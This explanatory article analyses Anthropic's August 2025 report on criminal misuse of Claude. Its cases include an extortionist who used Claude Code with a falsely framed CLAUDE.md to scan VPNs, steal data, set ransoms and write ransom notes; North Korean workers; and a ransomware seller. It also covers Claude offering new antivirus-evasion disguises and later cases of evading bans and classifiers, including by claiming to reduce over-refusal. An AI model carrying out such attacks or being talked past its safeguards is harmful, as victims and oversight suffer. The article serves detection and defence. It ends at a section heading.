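# Anthropic's August 2025 threat intelligence report on criminal misuse of Claude

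## What is the report, and how did a criminal use Claude Code for extortion?

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes ten cases in which criminals and state-linked groups used, or tried to use, the Claude family of AI models. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, published it on 27 August 2025. Alex Moix, Ken Lebedev and Jacob Klein wrote the report. Klein heads the company's Threat Intelligence team, which looks for serious misuse of Claude and works with the staff who build its safeguards. On the same day, Anthropic published a shorter announcement, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), which summarizes three of the ten cases.

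In nine of the ten cases, Anthropic's safeguards did not stop the activity at the start, so the August report is partly an account of the company's own failures. Anthropic said it published the report to help others in industry, government and research strengthen their defences. It had issued a similar report in March 2025, and it issued others in November 2025 and September 2026. The September 2026 report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), has the same title as the August 2025 announcement.

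The report gives several pages each to three cases: a criminal who stole organisations' data and demanded money to keep it private, North Korean workers who held remote technology jobs under false identities, and a seller of ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) who apparently could not have written it alone. It gives a page each to three more: a Chinese group attacking Vietnamese telecommunications and government systems, a Russian-speaking malware developer, and a North Korean malware group that gave up before sending Claude any prompts, after automated checks banned some of its accounts.

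The remaining four cases are about fraud. One criminal used Claude to profile victims from data that malware had stolen from their computers, and another used it to run a shop for stolen credit cards. The other two cases are a chatbot for romance scammers and a service for synthetic (made-up) identities. The identity service case has almost no content of its own. Apart from one opening sentence, its description repeats the text of the credit-card case, and The Hacker News, a security news site that summarised all ten cases, repeated that text's detail about rotating between card checkers as a fact about the identity service.

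From these cases Anthropic drew four headline claims:

- AI agents now carry out sophisticated cyberattacks, where earlier use of AI stopped at advice.
- AI lets people with few technical skills do work, such as developing ransomware, that used to take years of training.
- Criminals use AI throughout their operations, from profiling victims to running automated services.
- Fraudsters use AI at every stage of fraud, including analysing stolen data, stealing card details and creating false identities.

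The announcement has three claims because Anthropic combined the last two. In the August report, Anthropic added that the same patterns probably hold for all leading AI models. It inferred this, since its team can see only what people do with Claude.

The extortion case is the main evidence for the first claim. An agent here is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools and acting on the results. Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for programmers. It runs in the terminal, the text window where a user types commands to a computer. The user describes a job in ordinary language, and Claude Code reads the files, writes the code and runs the commands. In the loosest version of this, which programmers call "vibe coding", the user says what they want and leaves the code to the model. Anthropic adopted the term "vibe hacking" for the criminal counterpart, in which someone uses a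 coding agent to carry out operations on victims' networks.

### From a scan to a ransom note

Anthropic tracks the extortionist as GTG-2002. The letters stand for Generative Threat Group, its label for a person or group that it has seen abusing AI. ("Threat actor", or just "actor", is the security trade's word for whoever is behind malicious activity, identified or not.)

The human's largest contribution was a standing instruction file, prepared before the first attack. This is an ordinary feature of Claude Code. The contents of a text file named CLAUDE.md are automatically added to every conversation, as Anthropic explains in *Using CLAUDE.md files*, so that programmers don't have to repeat instructions such as coding standards. The extortionist filled the file with preferred methods of attack and a scheme for ranking targets, and falsely described the work as authorised security testing.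 In Anthropic's video *Threat Intelligence: How Anthropic stops AI cybercrime* (2025), Moix described the file as a guide to how the actor would suggest running the operation, and said it left Claude free to use whatever else it knew.

Claude Code then searched for victims by scanning thousands of VPN endpoints, the gateways through which staff reach an employer's network from outside. It wrote scripts that sorted the possible entry points by country and type of technology. In the video, the investigators explained that the human actor wanted organisations with a certain type of VPN, for which the actor might already have passwords or expected to guess them. Because sector did not matter, the case involved an odd mixture of organisations: a defence contractor, a financial institution, health care providers, emergency services, government bodies and at least one church.

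Once inside a network, Claude Code looked for the most important machines, such as the servers that control user accounts and those that hold databases, and extracted login details that gave access to other machines. The August report describes Claude as doing the scanning and extraction itself in one sentence, but as giving "guidance" to someone else moving through the network in the next. The user seems to have supplied at least some of the login details, since a session summary in the report begins with a request to break into companies using access details the user has provided. Anthropic simulated that summary, like the report's other samples, to illustrate the case, so it is weaker evidence than a transcript would be.

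Using an AI model at this point in an attack was rare and stayed rare. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Only 54 (6.5 per cent) had used Claude for lateral movement, which is moving from one machine to another inside a victim's network. Far more had used it to prepare malicious software beforehand.

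Security software on victims' machines can recognise well-known attack tools, so GTG-2002 had Claude Code alter one such tool and write new code to do a similar job. The actor also asked for ways to make malicious programs look like legitimate ones, and when one disguise failed, Claude offered another. Anthropic cites this when it warns that AI-generated attacks "adapt to defensive measures in real-time". The example is more modest than that phrase suggests, since the criminal had to try each disguise and see it fail before getting a replacement from Claude, though much sooner than from a human programmer.

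Claude Code then copied data out of the victims' networks and sorted it, extracting thousands of individual records with names, addresses, medical details, bank details and US social security numbers. The defence contractor's data included documents under American arms-export controls. Moix said Claude also found the church's list of donors.

A conventional ransomware gang would have encrypted the victims' files at this stage and sold them the key. This criminal had no need to, because the crime was data extortion, which means stealing information and demanding payment not to publish it. A victim with good backups can recover from encryption without paying, but backups don't stop a thief from publishing stolen files. Data extortion is also simpler, since the thief needs neither an encryption program that works reliably on a stranger's computers nor a decryption tool to hand over afterwards.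 But the threat depends entirely on what the files contain, so somebody has to read them.

Reading through stolen files used to be slow work, and this is where Claude's contribution to the case is easiest to see. An extortionist wants the highest ransom the victim will pay. The victim's accounts show how much cash it holds and what it could raise by a deadline, and its other files show what it would fear from a leak. A charity may fear its donors learning that their gifts are public, while a military contractor has to think about its licence and its next contract. Anthropic reports that Claude analysed the stolen financial data to work out suitable ransoms and wrote "profit plans" with several ways to make money from each victim, including blackmailing the organisation, selling the data to other criminals, and targeting the individuals named in it. A simulated plan in the report includes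 a field for the estimated chance of success.

Moix said that once Claude had collected the data, the actor asked it to analyse the data and devise an extortion scheme. For the church, Claude suggested threatening to reveal who the donors were and how much they gave.

Claude then wrote a separate ransom note for each victim, with exact financial figures, the number of employees and threats based on the regulations of the victim's industry. The notes appeared on the victims' screens when their machines started up. They demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, set deadlines of 48 to 72 hours and threatened penalties that increased in stages. When Claude had finished with one organisation, it moved on to the next, with what Moix called "some gentle steering" from the actor. Anthropic banned the accounts when it discovered the operation.

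### Seventeen organisations, more or less

The most widely repeated figure from the case, 17 organizations, is less certain than it looks. In the August report, Anthropic wrote that the operation was "potentially affecting at least 17 distinct organizations". In the announcement, it wrote that the actor "targeted at least 17". In the video, the actor "hit" about 17. Semafor's *Hackers use Anthropic's AI in large-scale cybercrime attempt* (2025) reported that the hacker had used the tool "to extort at least 17 companies", although some of the 17 were government bodies and religious institutions.

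A criminal can target an organisation without getting in, and can get in without finding anything worth demanding a ransom for. One of the simulated summaries lists abandoned targets, which suggests that some attempts failed, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic counted them among the 17. Anthropic clearly believes that several thefts were real, since it describes what the criminal took from particular kinds of victim. It does not say how many of the 17 organisations lost data or how many received a demand.

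The ransom figures have a smaller inconsistency. In the report's detailed account of the ransom notes, the range stops at $500,000. In its summary of the same case a few pages earlier, demands "occasionally" exceed that sum, and in the announcement they "sometimes" do. The Japan Times (2025) used the capped range, Gizmodo used the open-ended one in *Chatbot's Crime Spree Used AI to Grab Bank Details, Social Security Numbers*, and The Hacker News printed both in one article. Perhaps one or two demands exceeded $500,000 and Anthropic rounded the range, but neither of its documents confirms this or rules it out.

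The sources also disagree about when the operation took place. Anthropic wrote in August of 17 organisations "in just the last month", and its investigators spoke in the video of about a month. The Hacker News put the operation in July 2025. But *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic's full report that November on a later case, dates the vibe-hacking findings to June. If June is right, "the last month" cannot mean the month before publication, and Anthropic most likely wrote the passage early in the summer and did not update it.

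The Malaysian paper Daily Express, in *Hacker exploits AI chatbot in unprecedented cybercrime spree* (2025), said the operation lasted three months, citing NBC News. It attributed that figure to Anthropic's report, but the figure does not appear there. Gizmodo also said the operation lasted over three months. The one-month and three-month figures are compatible if the criminal was active for three months and reached 17 organisations in the busiest month, but that is a guess.

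It is unknown whether anyone paid, and neither the August report nor the announcement addresses the question. Daily Express and Gizmodo both reported that the number of payers and the total paid were unclear, although Gizmodo had opened its article by calling the scheme the most "profitable" of its kind to date, a description with no public basis.

Sources differ on how many criminals were involved, which matters because Anthropic's main lesson from the case is that one operator with an AI agent can have the impact of a whole team. *'Vibe-hacking' is now a top AI threat* (Field, 2025), an article for The Verge, refers to a "cybercrime ring". Klein, however, said the campaign appeared to come from an individual outside the United States, as both Gizmodo and Daily Express reported. Klein was in a far better position to know than Field, and the August report also describes a single cybercriminal.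 Anthropic has not explained how it ruled out a second operator.

### Who made the decisions?

The August report's boldest claim about GTG-2002 is that the criminal used Claude Code to make "both tactical and strategic decisions" about how best to penetrate a network, which data to take and how to frame the demands. In the same passage, Anthropic plays down the instruction file, calling it "simply a preferential guide". Klein went further, telling The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end" and that this was the most sophisticated use of agents for cyber offence Klein had seen.

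Eleven weeks later, Anthropic described the case rather differently. In a web post about a Chinese state-sponsored group it had caught using Claude Code for espionage, it compared that campaign with the summer's vibe hacking and wrote that in the earlier operations humans were "very much still in the loop, directing the operations".

The two descriptions differ less than they seem to, because executing an operation and directing it are separate jobs. Moix describes both in the video, saying that it was "as if Claude was on keyboard" and that the actor would "gently nudge" it. Moix also mentions the guide at the start and the request for an extortion scheme once the data had been stolen. The human also chose which VPNs to target, and so was involved at the beginning of each attack, at the shift from theft to blackmail, and at intervals in between.

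The word "tactical" is fair on this evidence. Someone who tells an agent to get into a network and find sensitive files leaves it to decide which machine to try next and which documents to copy, and Claude evidently made many such decisions. "Strategic" is much harder to defend, because nothing in the August report suggests that Claude came up with the plan, which was to steal data from anyone with a weak VPN, threaten to publish it and demand Bitcoin. Anthropic's announcement more carefully said that Claude "was allowed to" make these decisions, which implies that the criminal could have withdrawn that permission.

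The ransom amount is the best candidate for a strategic decision by Claude, which read the victims' financial accounts and proposed a figure. Claude also largely chose the threat for each victim. But its proposals were decisions only if nobody reviewed them, and Anthropic does not say whether the actor sent the notes as Claude wrote them or changed the sums first.

Later work from the same team points towards the more cautious reading. Guru and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the August report, called the espionage campaign "novel" because its operators had an AI agent chain together many stages of an attack on its own, from reconnaissance to data extraction. That would hardly have been novel if GTG-2002 had done the same a few months before. In the cyber cases Anthropic reported in September 2026, people still set the targets and reviewed the output, even though Anthropic by then judged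 AI's role to be increasingly autonomous.

Anthropic had a reason to stress Claude's independence in August, when it was presenting GTG-2002 as unprecedented, and to stress the human's control in November, when it was presenting an espionage campaign as an escalation from GTG-2002. Figures for how much of the work Claude and the human each did would settle the matter. For the espionage campaign, Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that humans stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points per hacking campaign. It has published nothing comparable for GTG-2002. Until it does, it is safest to read "end-to-end" as a claim that Claude had a part in every stage of the extortion, which the August report supports, and not as a claim that Claude could have carried it out unsupervised.

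## Did Claude let people without technical skills do skilled criminal work?

Anthropic's claim that AI can now stand in for years of training is partly a claim about the users' own skills. Conversation logs can show that Claude did the work, but they are much weaker evidence that the user could not have done it, because a skilled programmer who uses Claude to save time leaves much the same record as a novice who doesn't know where to start.

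The evidence comes mainly from the cases of the North Korean workers and the ransomware seller.

### The North Korean workers

North Korea (officially the DPRK) earns foreign currency by placing programmers in remote jobs at companies that do not know whom they have hired. This violates UN sanctions. Two Security Council resolutions from 2017 bar member states from giving North Koreans work permits and required them to send home, by December 2019, those already earning money on their territory. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), a group of eleven governments that tracks breaches of the sanctions, estimated in *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) that the workers earned between $350 million and $800 million in 2024, part of which pays for weapons. The workers may keep as little as 5 to 10 per cent of what they earn.

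They also have to hide where they are. In June 2025 the Justice Department announced charges in Massachusetts over a scheme in which Americans kept employers' laptops at home and let workers overseas operate them remotely. The group allegedly used the stolen identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 companies. Two of the Americans charged pleaded guilty, and The Washington Times (2026) reported sentences of 108 and 92 months.

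Claude helped with other parts of the deception, which Anthropic divides into four phases. The worker first builds a false identity, for which Claude supplied career histories and project portfolios. In one of the report's simulated conversations, the user asks which country a university is in and what an Australian phone number looks like. For the application and interview, Claude tailored CVs, rehearsed answers and helped in real time during coding tests. Once hired, the worker has to keep the job by delivering code, answering reviewers' comments and writing to colleagues. In the last phase, the wages go to the regime.

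Anthropic broke down what the workers used Claude for as follows.

| Kind of work | Share of activity | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Frontend development (the part of a website or app that users see) | 61% | Building pages and interface components |
| Programming and scripting | 26% | Python scripts, general coding tasks |
| Interview preparation | 10% | Mock interviews, practice answers |
| Backend development (the servers and systems behind it) | 3% | Server code, links between programs |

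Anthropic separately estimated that about 80 per cent of the use was consistent with active employment. The two sets of figures are consistent if some of the programming was for portfolios or hiring tests. But the table has no row for emails or false identities, although both are prominent in the report's text, so on its own it could describe any web developer who uses Claude at work. Anthropic also does not say how many accounts the table covers or what it counted as a unit of activity.

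The case for dependence therefore rests on what the workers asked Claude. According to Anthropic, they needed step-by-step guidance to build basic frontend components and relied on Claude for routine debugging, professional emails and explanations of workplace customs. Its simulated examples include questions about how to check whether the programming language Go is installed, how to use Outlook, what a colleague means by "our first picnic of the season", and what the typed smiley ^_^ means.

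Some of these questions are more revealing than others. The smiley is a kind popular in East Asia, so not recognising it suggests isolation from the internet more than poor English. One user asks what a database address means. A backend developer would be expected to know, but someone who builds web pages might not, and only 3 per cent of the work was backend. Another asks how to run Kafka, a system for passing data between programs, on Kubernetes, which manages software across many machines. Plenty of competent programmers would have to look that up. The samples are also simulated, so they can't show how common such questions were.

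Even so, Anthropic's wording becomes stronger. The case summary refers to "apparent dependency", and a page later this is "complete dependency on AI to function in technical roles". Anthropic wrote in the August report that AI had "effectively removed" the limit that years of specialised training placed on the number of workers, and in the announcement that AI had "eliminated" it.

The August report says that the workers held jobs at Fortune 500 companies (the 500 largest American companies by revenue), and attributes this to public reporting. In the announcement, Anthropic instead said that it had itself found North Koreans using Claude to get and keep jobs at such companies. The Justice Department had publicly said two months earlier that many Fortune 500 companies were among the employers in the Massachusetts case, but nothing public connects that scheme to the Claude accounts. The scheme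 also began in about 2021, before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so a job at a Fortune 500 company is weak evidence of what AI added.

### How skilled were the workers already?

Anthropic compares the Claude users with an older generation of North Korean workers, whom the regime recruited young and trained at institutions such as Kim Il Sung University. Skilled workers of that kind clearly existed before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. According to the Justice Department, an Atlanta blockchain company hired Kim Kwang Jin, who was using a stolen identity, in about December 2020. In March 2022 Kim allegedly altered the code of two of the company's smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency automatically, and took about $740,000.

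The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team describes a group in Laos whose developers freelanced for one American software company for eight years, until November 2024. A company is unlikely to keep contractors that long if they can't program, and for most of those years no chatbot could have done the programming for them.

The same group also had weaker members. An American cryptocurrency firm took on one of them, Choe Song Won, in October 2021 and soon ended the arrangement because Choe had missed project milestones. Ten months later Choe was freelancing for another American cryptocurrency firm, so at least one worker could fail at a job and still find another before chatbots arrived. New arrivals in Laos also learned programming and English from experienced colleagues before those colleagues left. That looks more like an apprenticeship than the elite schooling Anthropic describes, and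 the contrast between expert workers then and helpless ones now is too simple.

American prosecutors have described the workers as capable. Leah Foley, then US Attorney for Massachusetts, said that the regime had "trained and deployed" thousands of operatives, and a Boston press release from the Justice Department called the workers in the Massachusetts case "skilled". Neither statement rests on a published measure of skill. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, gave more detail in its contribution to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's report. It looked at the workers' projects in the UK, which ranged from ordinary websites to blockchain and AI applications, and saw "a broad range of technical expertise". But Mandiant's analysis concentrates on 2024, and by then the workers had AI tools. Neither a finished project nor a request to Claude is enough to tell how much skill the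 worker had.

In March 2024, a developer inside the online game Munchables, probably a North Korean IT worker, altered its smart contracts and took cryptocurrency worth $62.5 million. The thieves then struggled to move the money, cashed out only $6,220 and gave the rest back. In *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025), 38 North, a website that analyses North Korean affairs, judged that they were skilled at developing smart contracts but knew little about laundering. Someone who is good at one technical job might well ask Claude naive questions about a related one.

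Microsoft's observations support the same conclusion. Its June 2025 article *Jasper Sleet*, titled after Microsoft's name for one group of these workers, describes North Koreans using AI since 2024 to increase the scale and sophistication of their operations. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) reports that the workers used AI to put their faces on stolen identity documents, changed their voices with software during interviews, and used AI to help with emails once hired. They also had AI answer technical questions and write code, which let them meet expectations "even in unfamiliar domains", a phrase that implies they were familiar with others.

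If AI had eliminated the training bottleneck, the scheme should grow. Anthropic expected it to, partly because a worker with AI could probably hold several jobs at once. But the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team estimated that earnings fell modestly in 2024. This is only slight evidence against Anthropic's view, because the estimate has a wide range and many other things affect total earnings. The team also found that workers at one North Korean company in China often held more than one job at a time, which it attributed to their many false identities.

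Some of the workers Anthropic observed probably lacked the skills for their jobs, and Claude probably kept them employed longer than they would otherwise have managed. Extending that claim to the whole scheme goes well beyond the evidence. Requests to Claude are a poor sample for judging it, because workers who need constant help appear in them far more often than workers who rarely need help.

### The ransomware seller

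GTG-5004, as Anthropic calls the British-based seller, had been active on criminal forums since at least January 2025. The business was ransomware-as-a-service, in which the maker supplies the software and other criminals carry out the attacks. The seller offered three products:

- for $400, the ransomware itself;
- for $800, a full kit with a web console and tools for controlling infected machines;
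- for $1,200, a "crypter", which disguises programs so that security software on Windows does not recognise them.

According to Anthropic, the ransomware encrypted files on a computer's local drives and on shared network drives, and deleted the backup copies that Windows keeps. It also had features meant to evade security software. A separate tool decrypted the files of victims who paid. The seller claimed the products were only for education and research, but promoted them to criminals with video demonstrations.

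Anthropic concluded that the seller could not have built all this alone. It said the seller seemed unable to write the encryption, the defences against analysis or the code that manipulates the inner workings of Windows, and could not fix problems in them without Claude. The announcement describes a criminal "with only basic coding skills".

Readers have to take this on trust. For the North Koreans, Anthropic wrote sample questions to illustrate the gaps in their knowledge. For GTG-5004, it published examples of the seller's advertising but no questions, real or simulated. It did report that the software grew more sophisticated in stages, from basic encryption to better ways of delivering the malware, as the seller kept prompting. But either a novice who keeps asking for something better or a competent developer with a plan would produce that pattern.

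There is also little evidence of how well the business did. The August report says that the seller was "successfully marketing" the packages, which does not establish that anyone bought them. Anthropic's announcement goes further and says that the packages "were sold" to other cybercriminals, but Anthropic gives no sales figures and names no buyers or victims. Anthropic analysed the ransomware and called it capable, which is better evidence than the seller's advertising, but it published no outside test of whether the malware worked against up-to-date defences.

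If Anthropic is right about the seller, Claude let someone without the necessary skills make ransomware. But criminals who couldn't write ransomware could already rent it. Even a North Korean hacking group with custom ransomware began leasing another program from a Russia-based gang in early 2025, according to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. An extra seller matters if its products are cheaper or harder to detect than those already for sale, and nobody has published that comparison.

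### Knowing what to ask for

People who ask Claude for code may be able to write it themselves, as another of the August cases shows. A Russian-speaking developer used Claude to build malware that posed as Zoom or cryptocurrency trading tools, took screenshots and sent back stolen data. Anthropic said the developer knew Windows internals well and understood assembly, a kind of programming close to the machine's own instructions. The developer still "relied heavily on Claude for implementation". Samples of the malware appeared on VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files with many antivirus programs, within two hours of Claude writing the code.

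Here Claude seems to have saved time for someone who understood the work. Anthropic still called the case a "No-code malware development campaign", which is an odd description of someone who knows assembly, and it also applied the "no-code" label to GTG-5004. Both users asked for malware that could hide from analysis, so Anthropic presumably told them apart by how they asked. An expert can name a technique and notice when Claude gets it wrong, whereas a novice describes the result they want and pastes in the error message when it fails. Anthropic's investigators could see that difference, and it may well have justified their conclusion about GTG-5004, but they published nothing that shows it.

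In their later study, Guru and colleagues scored each of 832 banned accounts for risk, based on the threat the person posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. The correlation between the person's technical skill and the rest of the score was 0.28, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second, and the team saw more people of low and middling skill using Claude in live operations.

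This is the best statistical support for the idea that skill matters less than it did, but it comes from the same team and the same kind of record. The scores measure how worrying an account looked and, according to the study, do not predict whether an attack would succeed. Better detection may also explain part of the rise. Most importantly, there is no comparable figure from before AI, so the weak correlation doesn't show that AI weakened it.

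Other companies have mostly described AI as speeding attackers up. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported "productivity gains" in reconnaissance, deception and malware development. Microsoft found that people still directed the writing of malware from start to finish and used AI to work faster. It added that attackers no longer needed deep expertise at every stage, which supports part of Anthropic's claim. A criminal who understands Windows but not encryption can now get the encryption code from a model, but still needs some technical skill.

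Anthropic went further in September 2026, concluding that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. In the same report, it defined AI's "uplift" as how much more harm people caused with AI than they would have caused without it. The August cases show what people did with Claude, but not what they could have done without it. The bans could have provided some of that evidence. Workers who truly could not program without Claude should have started missing deadlines once they lost it, unless they switched to another model. A ransomware seller who was equally dependent on Claude should have stopped releasing improvements. Anthropic has not said whether either happened.

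## How did Anthropic find the misuse, and what did it change?

Anthropic explains how it found five of the nine cases that its safeguards did not initially stop: the extortionist GTG-2002, a Chinese campaign in Vietnam, the North Korean workers, the Russian-speaking malware developer and a chatbot for romance scammers.

### Hunting, tips and other people's reports

Anthropic says it found the Vietnamese campaign through "ad hoc threat hunting", as it did "the first case", presumably GTG-2002, which comes first in the August report. In security, threat hunting means searching records for malicious activity that existing alarms have missed. It depends on somebody deciding to look in the right place, so two successes are no guide to how many similar operations went unnoticed.

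The campaign in Vietnam lasted nine months. A Chinese-speaking actor had Claude write tools for scanning Vietnamese networks, help crack passwords, and plan how to move around inside the networks. Anthropic compared the activity with ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods maintained by the non-profit MITRE, and found that the actor had used Claude for 12 of its 14 tactics. That breadth is weak evidence of high risk, because Guru and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.27 among banned accounts between the range of techniques an actor used and the actor's risk score.

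Anthropic linked the actor to China on circumstantial evidence: its language, working methods and choice of targets. It thinks the campaign was probably gathering intelligence. Anthropic wrote in the August report that the actor "appears to have compromised" major telecommunications providers, government databases and agricultural management systems, but in the announcement it mentioned only "an attempt to compromise Vietnamese telecommunications infrastructure". It named no victims in either document and did not say when in the nine months its staff noticed the campaign.

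Anthropic used public reporting to find a large number of the North Korean workers' accounts, and found more by exchanging information privately with other organisations. Accounts found this way belong to people someone had already exposed, or to their associates. Those may well be the more careless workers, so their skill may not be typical of the whole group.

Anthropic found the romance-scam bot through a lead from an independent researcher. The bot ran on the messaging app Telegram, where more than 10,000 people used it each month. The number of victims is unknown. The bot offered AI models from several companies. Its operators advertised Claude as the "high EQ model" (EQ refers to emotional intelligence) and used other models for pictures. They aimed the service at targets in the United States, Japan and Korea, though most of the bot's own messages were in Chinese.

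Anthropic would have had trouble spotting such a bot from the conversations alone, because a request for a warm reply to a lonely person looks much the same whoever sends it. In April 2026, it faced the same problem with a network of more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people. Anthropic called the network a "cousin" of the 2025 case, and wrote in its September 2026 report that neither the deception nor how the apps made money was visible within any exchange.

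The report doesn't say how Anthropic found the other four cases. The ransomware seller advertised on criminal forums, and the criminal who profiled malware victims demonstrated the method on one such forum, so Anthropic may have found those two cases by working backwards from the posts.

### How Clio works

Anthropic found the Russian-speaking developer with Clio, a tool for seeing what people use Claude for without reading their conversations one by one. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the process:

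1. A model reads each conversation and writes a short description of it, such as what the user asked for.
2. Clio converts each description into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then groups the embeddings by a standard method called k-means, which assigns each one to the nearest of a fixed number of centres, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats.
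3. A model reads samples from each group and writes a title and summary.
4. Clio arranges the groups into broader categories, which an analyst can explore on a map and colour by, for instance, how often Claude refused.

The team tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew. It put 94 per cent in the right category, compared with the 5 per cent expected from random guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

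Grouping conversations by meaning can expose misuse that can't be seen in any single conversation. In one case, many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were coordinated and removed them.

Clio has four layers of privacy protection in ordinary use. Anthropic instructs the models that write the descriptions and the group summaries to leave out private information, Clio discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes any summaries that still identify someone. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a later paper, examines how well Clio resists attempts to extract private information when these protections are on. For safety work, Anthropic turns off the minimum group size and the final check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace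 results to individual accounts. The August report's description of Clio as "privacy-preserving" therefore fits its ordinary use better than the safety work in which Anthropic presumably caught the developer.

Clio caught a lone developer, which is a little surprising because Tamkin and colleagues warn that it is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single example of extreme misuse. But this developer returned repeatedly to refine the malware, through Claude's chat site, its programming interface and Claude Code. With no minimum group size, one persistent user's conversations could form their own group. However, Clio analyses conversations after they have taken place, and this malware had reached VirusTotal within hours.

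### Four accounts in October 2024

The one case of prevention involved "Contagious Interview", a North Korean campaign whose members pose as recruiters and give software developers coding tests that contain malware. On 22 October 2024, someone connected with the campaign created four Claude accounts. Automated checks banned two immediately. The person never returned to the other two and sent no prompts from any of the four.

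Anthropic says the bans caused the actor to abandon the two remaining accounts. The timing makes that plausible, but those accounts had passed the checks, and nothing in Anthropic's description suggests they wouldn't have worked. The misuse was therefore prevented partly because the actor gave up.

The accounts used internet addresses and domains that appeared in reports by Google and the security firm Silent Push. Anthropic does not say what triggered the bans. Its automated checks could have matched these addresses and domains, or its staff could have made the connection afterwards. If the automated checks did it, the case shows the value of sharing indicators of compromise, the technical traces (such as server addresses or file fingerprints) that defenders use to recognise an attack.

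Anthropic can only guess what the group wanted from Claude. One use it suggests is improving a malware program called OtterCookie, which it says the campaign has since developed, so the guess evidently draws on what the campaign did later. According to outside research that Anthropic cites, the campaign went on to produce new malware, adopt a new way of tricking victims, and compromise more than 140 of them worldwide. The bans kept these accounts from using Claude, but they may not have slowed the campaign, since its members could have used a different model, other Claude accounts that nobody noticed, or no AI at all.

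### What Anthropic did in each case

Anthropic's two August documents together give the following responses.

| Case | Ban reported? | Other measures |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-2002 (data extortion) | Yes | A tailored classifier and another new detection method; technical indicators shared with partners and authorities |
| North Korean workers | Yes | Better tools for collecting known indicators and matching them to accounts; findings shared with authorities |
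| GTG-5004 (ransomware) | Yes | New ways to detect people uploading, altering or generating malware; partners alerted |
| Vietnamese campaign | No | Extra monitoring and new detection systems; intelligence shared with authorities |
| Contagious Interview | Two of four accounts | None described |
| Russian-speaking developer | No | None described |
| Four fraud cases | No | None described |

The report doesn't mention a ban in the Vietnamese case, which stands out because the actor was probably a spy. Anthropic may have left the accounts open to watch them, which would fit the "additional monitoring" it reports. It may also have banned them without thinking this worth mentioning, as it presumably did with the fraudsters. Anthropic's wording doesn't settle the matter. It says it "disrupted" GTG-2002 but "identified and investigated" the Chinese actor. In the weapons section of its September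 2026 report, Anthropic defined "disrupted" as having banned every account it could link to an actor, but it didn't define the term in August 2025.

The August report says Anthropic "began developing" a classifier, an automated tool that screens activity for likely breaches of the rules, for operations like GTG-2002's. The announcement, published the same day, says Anthropic had "developed" it, so the report's text was probably older. Neither document says whether the classifier was running yet or how well it worked.

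A classifier for these crimes is hard to get right because much of what the criminals asked for was ordinary. When Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to check Anthropic's existing classifiers in 2024, they found that the classifiers often wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, and flagged harmless programming questions about security. North Korean workers wanted help with CVs, and GTG-2002 claimed to be a security tester. A classifier strict enough to stop them would also stop many honest job applicants and security staff.

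### Whack-a-mole

The Register, a British technology news site, objected that new abusive accounts replace the banned ones and that attackers learn to adapt to classifiers. Anthropic's own later cases are the best evidence for this objection.

In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The operator returned within days and soon began using new identities. The operator also adapted to a classifier by changing the platform to send biology requests to other companies' more permissive models, and added a test that failed if a request Claude would normally reject still reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code for this after being told that the purpose was to reduce excessive refusals.

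Bans are even less effective when the attacker uses someone else's account. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign in 2026 entirely on stolen keys to other customers' accounts, so the activity appeared to come from those customers. A ban also doesn't undo work that Claude has already finished. After Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a mass-surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service, the platform kept running on local models. Any copies of GTG-5004's ransomware that criminals already had would also keep working after a ban.

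Anthropic uses several measures so that no single one has to work alone. Claude may still refuse a request that gets past a classifier, and an investigator may later connect the account to others. When companies resell access to Claude without permission, Anthropic tries to trace accounts to the organisation behind them and act against the whole group. Companies can also help each other find misuse by sharing what they discover. OpenAI, for example, told Anthropic about offenders who had returned to OpenAI's platform, and the tip led Anthropic to a network producing fake grassroots political posts in Kenya.

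Blocking attackers can also be useful if it drives them to weaker tools. A bird flu researcher who had evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions used Claude for weeks in 2026 to plan risky experiments. Because classifiers blocked such work on the stronger models, the researcher used only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which were among the weakest then available. Anthropic judged that most of their help was clerical.

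The weakness in this argument is that people blocked from one model may find another that is nearly as good. The Chinese AI company Zhipu tried to extract the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable model to train its own model. When Fable's safeguards got in the way, Zhipu's staff switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, whose safeguards they considered weaker. Layered defences at one company can't prevent this switching, and sharing information helps only if competitors act on what they learn. heise online's *Threat report*, a German news article on the August cases, doubted whether competitors would be as willing as Anthropic to admit to loopholes in their own models.

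### Safeguards since August 2025

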